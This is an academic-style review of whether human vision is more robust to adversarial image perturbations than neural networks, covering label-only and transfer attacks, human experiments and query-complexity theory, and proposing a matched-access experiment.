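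Goodfellow gives a security example of the same trade-off. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with every failed attempt. If the system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test the glasses at home. No one can buy a copy of a particular human viewer, so the surrogate has to be a network that happens to respond to images as a person does.

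### The nearest experiments

Apparently no one has published an experiment that imposes all four limits on a network, or one that runs the same adversarial search on people and networks. Several studies include parts of such an experiment.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) have people judge similarity during the search. Their program makes a small set of altered pictures, queries the network for labels, and hides every picture that still gets the original label. A person then picks the remaining pictures that look most like the original, and the program uses these choices to decide what kind of picture to generate in the next round.

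In the longest version, the person completed 180 rounds, choosing two pictures out of at most four each time, so the network answered 720 queries. A shorter version took three rounds of 20 pictures, or 60 queries. It could be this short because the program changed only the strength of red, green and blue across the whole picture, so there were only three numbers to find. These tests allowed few queries and the network returned only labels, but its answers were noiseless and it never changed.

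Salamati and colleagues checked whether the judgements depended on who made them. Twenty people each chose the five closest pictures from sets of up to 20, and on average a person's selection differed from the group's by less than one picture. People therefore judged similarity fairly consistently, but this is little evidence of how consistently they would label a picture on the border between two categories.

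The study also tested the search on robustly trained networks that classify handwritten digits. The search fooled them on 46.7% to 83.3% of pictures, while a one-step white-box attack fooled them on 0% to 36.7%. The white-box attack had to stay within the perturbation limit used in training, but the search had no numerical limit and only had to leave the digit readable. The results therefore don't show that labels are more useful than gradients.

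*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) also asked people to judge images, in this case whether faces looked digitally altered. With larger changes, the attack's success rate rose from 76.0% to 95.6%, and the accuracy of the viewers' majority answers rose from 47% to 64%.

Psychologists have a method much closer to a label-only attack on a person. An observer labels pictures covered in random noise. The experimenter then averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. The result, called a classification image, estimates the pattern the observer uses to tell the categories apart. HopSkipJump estimates gradients with almost the same calculation, and *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies the psychologists' version to networks.

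*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* reports a test of this method on people and on a face recognition network called VGG-Face. Both labelled noisy versions of a gender-neutral face as male or female. The researchers computed a classification image for each and concluded that people and the network used similar information. The neutral face is near the decision boundary, like the boundary image in HopSkipJump, but the experiment stops after one estimate. An attacker altering a clearly male or female face would take a step, estimate again, and repeat to make the alteration smaller.

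### Design of a matched-access experiment

The missing experiment would continue that search on both people and networks, using the same program and asking the same question. It could use photographs of pandas, and of other animals paired in the same way, with the following targets and limits.

| Part of the design | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A standard ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a robust Swin-L | One volunteer for each photograph and surrogate condition |
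| Question | Panda or gibbon, according to which score is higher | Panda or gibbon, with unlimited viewing time |
| Budget | 1,000 labels, with results also recorded at 50, 100 and 300 | The same, in blocks with rests |
| Flips, blur and drift | Simulated, separately and together | Present already, and measured with repeated pictures |
| Surrogates | None, standard networks or robust networks | The same |

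*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that apparent agreement between people and networks depended on the available answers and the choice of images, so the experimenters would have to keep the answer options fixed and pick the photographs before running any attack. At three seconds per answer, 1,000 questions take 50 minutes, so 100 photographs with three surrogate conditions would need 300 volunteers for about an hour each.

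The human tests should come first because their results can set the limits for the networks. Every tenth question would repeat one of a few fixed pictures. The experimenters could then estimate the flip rate from errors on the clearest pictures, and the blur from how answers change between clear and ambiguous ones. A steady shift in answers during the session would be a sign of drift. However, repeated pictures can show only that the boundary has moved past them. To estimate how fast it turns, the experimenters would have to compare classification images from early and late blocks, probably combining many volunteers because each gives so few answers.

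Flips are easy to simulate by reversing a network's label at random. For blur, the program can draw the label at random with probabilities based on the network's scores, which is one of the noise models that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used. The same setting would produce a wider blur in networks whose scores change more slowly across the image space, so the experimenters would have to adjust it for each network to match the blur's width in terms of distance. Adding noise to the input would not work at the blur level in the illustrative profile, because on a full-size photograph the noise would need a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white.

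To simulate drift, the experimenters could retrain several copies of a network slightly differently and move its weights gradually from one copy to the next. With white-box access, they can measure how fast the gradient changes direction and adjust the speed of the drift to match the human estimate. They would also need to check that accuracy on ordinary photographs stays the same. A control would use the same versions of the network in random order, so that any further loss in the drifting condition would come from the steady change rather than the variety of networks.

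The search should be as strong as the limits allow. It could combine PopSkipJump's treatment of noise with a space of about 1,000 smooth patterns, and give older answers less weight. In the surrogate conditions, the search would also use priors. Two controls would show how much the answers contribute: a transfer attack without queries, and random smooth patterns tested with the same number of labels.

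The main outcome should be the boundary distance along the direction found, measured with new questions after the search. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that success rates are a poor basis for comparing targets with different amounts of noise, because a noisy target also mislabels some unaltered pictures. For a network, the experimenters can switch off the simulated noise and find the distance exactly. For a person, they can show about 100 pictures along the direction and find the point where the person answers "panda" and "gibbon" equally often. Dividing the boundary distance along a random smooth pattern by the distance along the direction found shows how much the search gained from the target's answers.

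New viewers should also label the final pictures. A search that starts from a gibbon may leave enough of it visible that "gibbon" is a reasonable answer, in which case the attack has not fooled the network. If this happens with every picture, the experimenters could use the more sensitive question from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants in that study looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one more like a given category. To keep the access equal, the networks would have to answer the same question by comparing their scores for the two versions.

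## The same altered images shown to people and to networks

A transfer attack needs no search on the target, so researchers can test people and networks with the same pictures. The measured effect on people ranges from barely detectable to very large, mainly because researchers have used different surrogates and asked different questions.

Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs at people and asked them to choose between two classes. Veerabadran and colleagues report the paired comparisons in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) summarise them in a Google DeepMind post, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people which of nine kinds of animal they had just seen.

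| | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues | Gaziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 389 to 396 in each main experiment | 119 |
| Viewing time | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Unlimited | 200 milliseconds |
| Perturbation limit | L∞, 32/255 (40/255 in one test) | L∞, 2/255 to 16/255 | L2, 30 in the main results |
| Question | Cat or dog? | Which version is more cat-like? | Which of nine animals? |
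| Surrogates | Ten networks, some behind a model of the retina | A group of networks | A ResNet-50, standard or adversarially trained |

A change with an L2 length of 30 alters each pixel value by about 20/255 on average. It is about five times as long as a change that alters every pixel value by 4/255, the usual L∞ limit.

### Shifts in forced choices

In one experiment with unlimited viewing time, the researchers altered a photograph in two ways. For example, they altered a photograph of a vase so that networks labelled one version "cat" and the other "truck". Participants saw both and had to choose the more cat-like one. Neither looked like a cat, and Elsayed and Mozer report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. If the alterations had no effect on people, they would choose each version half the time.

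At the smallest limit, 2/255, people chose the image altered so that networks would classify it as a cat on 52% of trials. A network that had not served as a surrogate made the corresponding choice on 85.3%. People made this choice more often as the changes became larger, and their average over all four limits was between 55% and 57%. They also changed their choices when the researchers asked about the other class, so they were not simply picking the clearer picture.

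Inattention explains little of the difference between people and the network. People would have to guess randomly on 94% of trials for guessing alone to bring 85.3% down to 52%.

With a shift of this size, the pattern influences which of two vases seems slightly more cat-like, but people still see a vase. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture, even at 16/255. Such answers would also be a poor guide for an attacker. Answers that are right 52% of the time have a flip rate of 48%, so an attacker would need 625 times as many of them as noiseless ones.

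Elsayed and colleagues ran a similar test with a single picture. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane to make networks label it "dog", then made people choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the intended class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Since both answers were wrong, the test shows that the alteration biased people's choice between them, but it can't show that anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog.

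Other experiments give people a different task, matching a network's label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report reliable agreement between people and networks on pictures including television static, collages and handwritten digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports much weaker agreement, which fell to near chance after the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Some participants apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. A person can guess that a network would label a striped pattern "school bus" without seeing a bus in it.

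### Mistakes after a brief look

In their main test, Elsayed and colleagues measured actual mistakes. For about a sixteenth of a second, a participant might see a picture of a cat that had been altered to make networks answer "dog". Next, a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns limited how long the participant could process the picture. The participant then pressed a button for "cat" or "dog".

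Any pattern can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each pattern upside down, which kept its size and texture but misaligned it with the picture. The upside-down patterns changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Right side up, the patterns fooled the same networks 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and the test. Neither network had served as a surrogate for creating the patterns, and one had been adversarially trained.

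People also made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up, but the difference was much smaller than for networks. Veerabadran and colleagues report what appear to be the same data, with 38 participants and the same group sizes, and estimate the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Pictures that fooled networks more than half the time therefore added only a few errors per hundred answers from people, even though they had hardly any time to look.

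A longer look did not remove the effect completely. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, about 50 people made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of those with the misaligned pattern. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that some of this difference could come from the aligned pattern covering important parts of the animal, rather than making a cat look like a dog.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. The brain has many feedback connections that most image classifiers lack, and given enough time, these connections may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may remain highly vulnerable, but to patterns that an attacker can't find by using networks without feedback.

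### Pictures made on adversarially trained networks

Gaziv and colleagues found much more effective patterns by adversarially training the surrogate. Pictures made on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. When the pictures were made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time.

This figure is corrected for random slips. Each participant also classified plain blue circles and triangles, and the researchers used mistakes on these shapes to estimate how often people slipped. Showing the altered photographs for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on an especially brief look.

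The attack could also make people give a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. People named the target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Blending the photograph with a real photograph of the target animal had almost no effect at the same L2 length. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can withstand random changes of this length, so the direction of the change matters for people as it does for networks.

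The attack still needs a fairly large change to the image. Even with the most effective surrogate, people chose the target animal more than 10% of the time only when the change had an L2 length above about 9. A change within an L∞ limit of 4/255 has an L2 length of at most 6.1, so attacks made on these surrogates within that limit would seldom make people give the wrong answer the attacker chose.

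Robust surrogates may work on people for the same reason they work on robust networks, which is that they lead the attacker to make broader changes. But stronger adversarial training did not always help. A surrogate trained at an L2 limit of 3 produced more effective images than those trained at 1 or 10.

The surrogate's design can also affect how well altered images influence people. Veerabadran and colleagues altered photographs using either a vision transformer or a convolutional network, a category that includes ResNets. When people had to choose which version looked more like the target class, they chose the transformer's version more often. The transformer's patterns followed edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to prefer the version whose pattern had more edges. The effects of both standard surrogates were still small.

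### How people compare with a similar network

Gaziv and colleagues could not run a white-box attack on a person, so they compared people and networks using a transfer attack. They tested the altered pictures on a second adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had the same design and training as the surrogate but different random starting weights. The changes typically had to be about twice as large for people to make errors at the same rate as this network.

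By this measure, people are about twice as robust as that kind of network in L2 length. The gap between people and standard networks is far larger. Images altered using one standard ResNet-50 fooled another very effectively but barely changed people's answers.

The factor of two may exaggerate the difference in robustness. A second network with the same design and training resembles the surrogate much more closely than a brain does, so the surrogate's patterns should work better on it. People could have a decision boundary just as close to the original images as the network's and still appear more robust because the attack didn't move the images in the most direct direction toward it.

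Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds on how easily people's answers change. They also combined answers from at least two people for each picture, so the results do not show which patterns would affect almost everyone and which only certain viewers.

An attacker might do better with a surrogate fitted to one person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) addresses a related problem, fitting networks to differences in how people perceive images. It generated images near networks' decision boundaries to find ones that people perceive differently, then used a limited number of human answers to fit networks to this variation. A network fitted this way might predict a particular viewer's mistakes better than a general one, but an attacker would have to use some of the allowed queries to fit it.

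### When the original label is no longer right

If most people see a crab in an altered photograph of a dog, "dog" may no longer be the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume that a small change does not alter the true class. They could defend this assumption because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

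The assumption is less secure for the pictures from Gaziv and colleagues. Even the longest viewing time was under a second, so people might correct some of their answers after a longer look. But if a careful viewer still sees a crab, the attack has changed the picture's content, and a network that answers "crab" has not made a mistake.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how often this problem affects the usual robustness scores. Their best network correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. On average, the three people were 25% less accurate on these pictures than on the unaltered versions.

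The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid, meaning the original label no longer seemed to fit. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label or one chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object from the original class.

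To estimate human accuracy on the full test, the researchers assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right.

| | All pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Network errors per human error | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The estimate supports the claim that networks are closer to human performance than they appear from their scores. The network is 26 points behind people if they would score 100%, but only 17 points behind if they would score 90.46%. Removing the invalid pictures does not narrow the gap further, because the human score rises as much as the network's. The ratio of network errors to human errors doubles, since many of the human errors were on pictures with no right answer.

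Another way to score the pictures would be to accept the label most people give after the attack. Counting the 284 shared answers as correct would raise the network's accuracy on all pictures from 73.71% to about 76.5%. The ambiguous pictures would still need separate treatment, because no label clearly fits them.

The human scores are probably somewhat too high. People sometimes mislabel even unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. If they got 3% of the other 7,371 pictures wrong, their accuracy on the full test would fall by 2.2 points. The score for valid pictures is also partly circular, because the same people helped decide which pictures were valid. The figures are a rough estimate because they come from only three people, all from the research team.

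The comparison also gives the attacker unequal access to people and the network, because AutoAttack altered every picture to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how well people would perform if an attacker targeted them directly.

The human score on such a test also depends on which network the attacker targets. Pictures made to attack a standard network would fool it almost every time but would rarely change what people see. Attacks on more robust networks affect people more, so the human score falls as the targeted network becomes more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training will level off near 90% accuracy however much computing power researchers use. This is close to their estimate of human accuracy, which they take as a sign that invalid pictures cause the limit.

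### Changes that hide the object but keep the label

A network can also be too insensitive to a change. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reverses the usual attack by making large, visible changes that leave the network's label the same. The method lowers the network's loss on the true label while keeping the altered picture at least a given L2 distance from the original. A network may still label a picture "horse" with near-total confidence when people see only coloured noise in the altered version.

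The paper's human data come from a pilot with five people and 260 judgements, although the aim stated in its subtitle is to measure the gap between people and models. Most of its evidence comes from networks used as substitutes for people. The table compares the human results with those from the main substitute, a VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 pictures. A dash means there is no figure for that distance.

| Minimum L2 length of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
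|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attacked pictures | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| VGG-11, attacked pictures | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | – | 48.5% |
| VGG-11, random noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | – | 14.5% |

The target network's accuracy is 100% throughout, partly because Borji kept only pictures that the network labelled correctly both before and after the attack. The results still show that it can correctly label some pictures that people usually cannot. At the two largest distances, people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time, while the target network labelled the pictures with near-total confidence.

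The pilot also suggests that VGG-11 is a poor substitute for people. At a distance of 5, random noise reduced its accuracy to 20%, while people still recognised half of the pictures. At a distance of 16, VGG-11 recognised almost half of the attacked pictures, while people recognised hardly any. Each human percentage for altered pictures comes from a small sample, about 12 to 23 judgements for attacked pictures and probably a similar number for noisy ones, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

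Borji relies mainly on VGG-11 for evidence that the attack preserves more recognisable detail than random noise of the same length. People's results in the two conditions are too close to tell apart with so few judgements. There is better support for the claim that the target network keeps its label after people can no longer see the object, because that claim does not depend on VGG-11.

Adversarial training gave no protection against this attack. A network that was 45% accurate under an ordinary white-box attack kept its original label on every heavily altered picture. Training a network to keep its label under small changes does not train it to change the label when a large change has removed the object.

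### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared the robustness of 118 networks with their scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library for comparing networks with biological vision. Some of the tests compare a network's internal signals with recordings from primate brains. Others compare its answers with people's or measure its accuracy on distorted pictures. They ran AutoAttack on the networks but collected no new human data.

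Average similarity to biological vision predicted robustness only weakly. Scores on the brain-recording tests explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Scores on the tests of human-like answers explained 7.1% at an L∞ limit of 0.25/255 and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness at 0.5/255 or 1/255. Scores on several of these tests correlated negatively with robustness at the larger limits.

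Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those of texture and shape. A few measure how well a network predicts the brain's responses to textures. Others show the network an object with a conflicting texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and measure how often it classifies the image by shape. A network that relies on shape may be harder to fool with fine-grained patterns, but these correlations do not show that making a network more human-like would make it more robust.

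The relationship is also weak in the other direction. Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers in pairs, using 1,008 pictures and 60 people, and found that the classifiers matched human answers only at about chance level. Each human answer agreed with exactly one classifier in a pair, so the average score had to be 50%. But a classifier that drew its category boundaries where people do would have matched most of the answers. In a simulation, such a classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them, while the highest real score was 51.3%.

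Even when all ten people who saw a picture gave the same answer, each classifier still agreed with them only about half the time. The same was true when people said they were certain.

The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks gave the same answer as a person 67.3% of the time, while two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. The networks that were most accurate under attack did not match people's answers noticeably more often than the others did.

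These disagreements do not contradict the networks' robustness scores, because the pictures came from an image generator and were not slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network classifies pictures far from its training photographs. Two robust networks can therefore classify such pictures differently from each other and from people.

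## What surviving a limited attacker shows

Small image changes designed using standard neural networks rarely alter what people see. This would be strong evidence that human vision is robust if the same changes would have fooled a vulnerable viewer. But an attack can fail because the attacker knew too little about the target.

### Three claims about a failed attack

Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labels on the panda photograph and the viewer still answers "panda". Someone describing this result could be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

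| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit | A proof that covers every permitted change to the photograph |
| No attacker could find one with 1,000 labels | A proof that covers every possible way to choose the queries |
| This attack did not find one | A single run of the attack |

Each claim implies the ones below it but not the ones above it.

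It is usually impractical to prove that a network has no adversarial examples. Djilani and colleagues note that computing a network's exact accuracy under the worst permitted changes to its inputs is intractable in general. For the usual perturbation limits, it is NP-hard even with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the network grows. Running an attack gives only an upper limit on this accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower that limit.

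The gap between the claims can be large. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, BASES changes the adversarially trained ResNet-50's label on 2.83% of photographs, while AutoAttack changes it on 43.84%. So at least 42% of the photographs that survive BASES have an adversarial example within the same limit.

Concluding that a budget is too small for any attacker is also risky. With 100 labels, the newer DPAttack fooled a standard ResNet-50 more than four times as often as HopSkipJump. Someone who knew only the older attack could easily have thought that 100 labels were too few.

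### A minimum number of queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove a result in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* that covers every label-only attacker. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm that produced the classifier. Only the training examples and any random choices made during training are hidden.

The attacker queries a two-class classifier, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. The attacker then loses access and must produce a rule that gives a permitted change for every possible input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker succeed against 99% of the classifiers that training could have produced.

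The theorem gives a lower limit:

query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p)

Here κ, the share of classifiers on which the attacker may fail, is 1%. The value p is the largest share of possible classifiers against which any single fixed rule succeeds.

The formula comes from a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, there are 2^q possible sets of answers, so the attacker can reach at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works against at most a share p of the possible classifiers, so together they work against at most a share 2^q × p. If the best fixed rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The formula guarantees that 1,000 labels are too few only if the best fixed rule works against fewer than about one classifier in 10³⁰¹.

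An attacker must make many queries if training could have produced many classifiers with different weak points and no single set of changes works against many of them. The queries are needed to find out which of these classifiers is under attack.

### Vulnerable but expensive to attack

In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, two classes of points lie on two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example, so the bends in its boundary depend on where the training examples lie. An attacker who queries the classifier near one bend learns almost nothing about a distant one. To cause nearly as many errors as possible, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples.

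A linear classifier would separate the same two classes with a straight line. The attacker could locate the line with two binary searches, each finding one point on it, however many training examples there were. Both classifiers can have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, but the nearest-neighbour classifier's are much harder for the attacker to find.

High query complexity is therefore different from robustness. If the straight line runs midway between the two classes, the permitted changes may be too small to reach it. In that case the query complexity is zero, because no attacker can cause errors, and one who makes no queries does as well as any other.

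A classifier can also be extremely accurate and still have adversarial examples that take many queries to find. Głuch and Urbanke discuss a network that separates points on two nested spheres in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate is about 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker with full knowledge of the network can make it mislabel about half of the points by moving them a short distance. For a simplified version of such a network's errors, they prove that an attacker needs at least a number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions. They expect an attacker to succeed with a number proportional to the square of the dimensions.

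The theorem is less useful for analysing an attack on one photograph, because it concerns a rule for all inputs. An attacker who wants to move only one point across the nearest-neighbour boundary can make every query near that point and may succeed quickly.

It also guarantees little for standard image networks, because they share many weak points. The LGV attack uses no queries and fools a standard ResNet-50 on 87.39% of photographs, well over half of a white-box attacker's success rate. A fixed rule of this kind probably works against many networks with similar training, so p would be close to 1 and the minimum number of queries close to zero. Nobody knows what p would be for human viewers. If people's weak points differ from person to person, p could be very small, and every viewer could be vulnerable but still take many queries to attack.

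### Survival as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much survival tells us. Suppose a viewer is either vulnerable or robust. After the viewer survives an attack on one photograph,

new odds of being robust = old odds × P(survival if robust) / P(survival if vulnerable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a vulnerable viewer has a 0.95 probability of surviving an attack under human-level access, and a robust one has a 0.99 probability. The ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who began with even odds and then saw the viewer survive would be only 51% confident that it is robust.

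AutoAttack fools a standard ResNet-50 on every photograph at 4/255, so the network is vulnerable. If it still survives nearly every attack when the attacker has only human-level access, then a person surviving under the same limits doesn't show that humans are more robust than the network.

The argument depends on the standard network surviving, which apparently no one has tested under all four limits. The flat-boundary estimates suggest that it would survive at 4/255, because the attacker would need a change about four times as long as that limit allows. But with 50 noiseless labels and the larger L∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack fools it on 55% of photographs. If a vulnerable viewer would do as badly, surviving that attack would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

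Testing more photographs can turn a small ratio into a large one, but only if the probabilities are accurate. If the viewer survives on all 100 photographs and the results are independent, the ratio of 1.04 grows to about 62. But if a vulnerable viewer's chance of survival is 0.985 instead of 0.95, the ratio grows to only 1.7. No one knows this probability for people to within a few percentage points.

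### Attacks that distinguish the two kinds of target

A better test would use an attack that usually fools vulnerable networks and usually fails on robust ones. The table uses results from Djilani and colleagues to compare the share of photographs that survive various attacks on two ResNet-50 networks at 4/255. The SignFlip figure for the standard network is the earlier estimate, and the two figures for the fixed pattern come from slightly different surrogates.

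| Attack | Standard network survives | Adversarially trained network survives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern for all photographs | 92.9% | 99.0% | 1.07 |
| SignFlip, 1,000 labels | 70–80% | 95.7% | 1.2–1.4 |
| BASES | 18.9% | 97.2% | 5.1 |
| LGV | 12.6% | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| TREMBA | 10.4% | 96.4% | 9.2 |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 56.2% | Unlimited |

SignFlip is the closest of these attacks to an attack on a person, but surviving it is weak evidence about which network is the target. Surviving BASES is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5.1. If the odds were even beforehand, one photograph that survived BASES would raise the probability that the target is the adversarially trained network to 84%.

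BASES also needs few queries when its surrogates suit the target. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) report in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* that its patterns fooled standard label-only networks on almost every picture with fewer than two queries. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on over 90% of pictures with fewer than three. A person could answer that many questions about each of hundreds of photographs, so the number of queries would no longer be the main obstacle.

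### When the surrogate does not resemble the viewer

The ratio of 5.1 applies to a choice between two networks. Applying it to a person assumes that a vulnerable person would fall for the same patterns as a standard ResNet-50. Cai and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they expect an image that fools several surrogates to fool the target too. They recommend a varied group of surrogates for this reason, but even a varied group of image networks may have little in common with a brain.

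The assumption fails when BASES uses robust surrogates. The standard ResNet-50 then survives the attack on 82.1% of photographs, although every one of those photographs has an adversarial example within the limit. The robust Swin-L survives it on 87.5%, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.07, about the same as for the fixed pattern.

A vulnerable person could be in the same position as that ResNet-50. Suppose there is an even chance that the surrogates suit a vulnerable viewer. If they do, the viewer survives 19% of the time. If they don't, the viewer survives 97% of the time, as often as a robust viewer would. A vulnerable viewer therefore survives 58% of the time on average, so surviving one photograph favors robustness by a likelihood ratio of 97/58, or about 1.7.

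Adding photographs would not solve this problem. If the viewer survives all of them, the results practically rule out a vulnerable viewer whom the surrogates suit, but they are no evidence against a vulnerable viewer whom the surrogates don't suit. If there is an even chance that a surrogate is suitable, the ratio cannot exceed 2, so a viewer initially judged 50% likely to be robust cannot be judged more than 67% likely. If the chance is only one in ten, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11.

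Researchers can make a failed attack on people more informative by showing that the surrogate networks used to design it can affect people. Gaziv and colleagues found that large image changes made using adversarially trained networks usually led people to give the wrong answer, so these networks must capture some of what people respond to. People's resistance to smaller changes made using the same networks is therefore better evidence of robustness than their resistance to changes made using standard networks.

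### The case that limited access explains the difference

The monkey experiment gives the clearest reason to suspect that weak attacks make biological vision look more robust than it is. If Guo and colleagues had stopped on the second of the six days, they would have measured little more than a third of the effect they finally found for the smallest changes. Random noise and blends with other images had much smaller effects, and they think this explains why their field had systematically underestimated the effect of small changes.

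Targeted changes to pictures could even reverse a neural site's preferences. Changes with an L2 length of 10 raised the average response to pictures from a site's least preferred categories to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from its preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred categories. But the animal might still have recognised the objects by combining signals from many neurons.

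In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the small pictures that fooled both people and a strong network are weaker evidence because some no longer showed the original object clearly.

On this view, attackers have found few adversarial examples for people because they have no gradient and no close copy of the viewer. The evidence makes this plausible, especially when people are compared with adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't show that any small change to the panda photograph would make a person see a gibbon.

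### The case that people really are more robust

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, propose the "crocodile conjecture", that no change to a photograph of bananas within an L∞ limit of 0.01 would make a person see a crocodile. But at that limit, they made a standard ResNet-50 label the bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile.

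They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, no one knows whether adversarial examples for people exist. The usual methods of finding them don't work on people, they explain, because human perception is stochastic, depends on the sequence of pictures and provides no gradients. Much the same limits make a standard network hard to attack under human-level access. The researchers still infer an important difference between people and networks from the fact that only networks are known to be vulnerable. This inference treats the lack of a known example as evidence that none exists, so its strength depends on how good the searches have been.

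Wichmann and Geirhos also review differences that appear without an attacker. In one experiment, people correctly identified about 50% to 60% of pictures with heavy random noise, while the networks identified about 6%, which is chance level. The noise was not aimed at the weaknesses of either people or networks, so unequal access cannot explain this difference.

The gap on distorted pictures has since narrowed. Some networks trained on at least 14 million images come close to human accuracy across many kinds of distortion, and two exceed it on average. None comes close to people on blurred pictures, however. Resistance to random noise is also only indirect evidence of resistance to attacks.

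Transfer attacks provide more direct evidence, since the attacker queries neither people nor the target network. These attacks probably fool networks more than people partly because the surrogate resembles the target network more closely. But people also resist small changes made using surrogates that can fool them with larger changes, so part of their advantage over standard networks is probably real. Their advantage over adversarially trained networks is much smaller and less certain.

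### Buckner's criticism and the security reply

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines the assumption that only human-like performance counts as intelligent with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. He draws a comparison with studies of apes and children in which the children sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen. Researchers could easily overlook how much the children's surroundings helped them.

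Buckner applies the criticism to adversarial examples in two ways. First, a network has to choose a label even for a meaningless pattern, while a person can say it looks like a duck without believing it is one. Second, networks may respond to useful features that people can't detect. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial examples classified ordinary pictures well, and networks trained without the features that made them vulnerable became less accurate. In his view, a network that uses such features isn't necessarily making an unintelligent mistake.

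Firestone's criticism also applies to access. Comparing a network under white-box attack with a person under a transfer attack gives the person an advantage unrelated to the quality of human vision, much as the caregiver's lap gave the children one. His rule that each test should fit the system being tested would require an attack aimed at the person.

Security researchers usually reply that a defender must plan for the strongest attacker. Weights can leak, attackers can build surrogates, and a better attack may appear after deployment. Głuch and Urbanke note that most defences without a proof fail against a strong enough attacker. Buckner accepts that his argument does not make adversarial examples less of a practical threat.

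The reply is right about how to protect a network, but it doesn't justify comparing a network's result against a strong attacker with a person's result against a weak one. Someone choosing between a person and a network to check photographs today can reasonably count attackers' lack of access to the brain in the person's favour. But that lack of access doesn't show that the person's decision boundary lies farther from the photograph than the network's.

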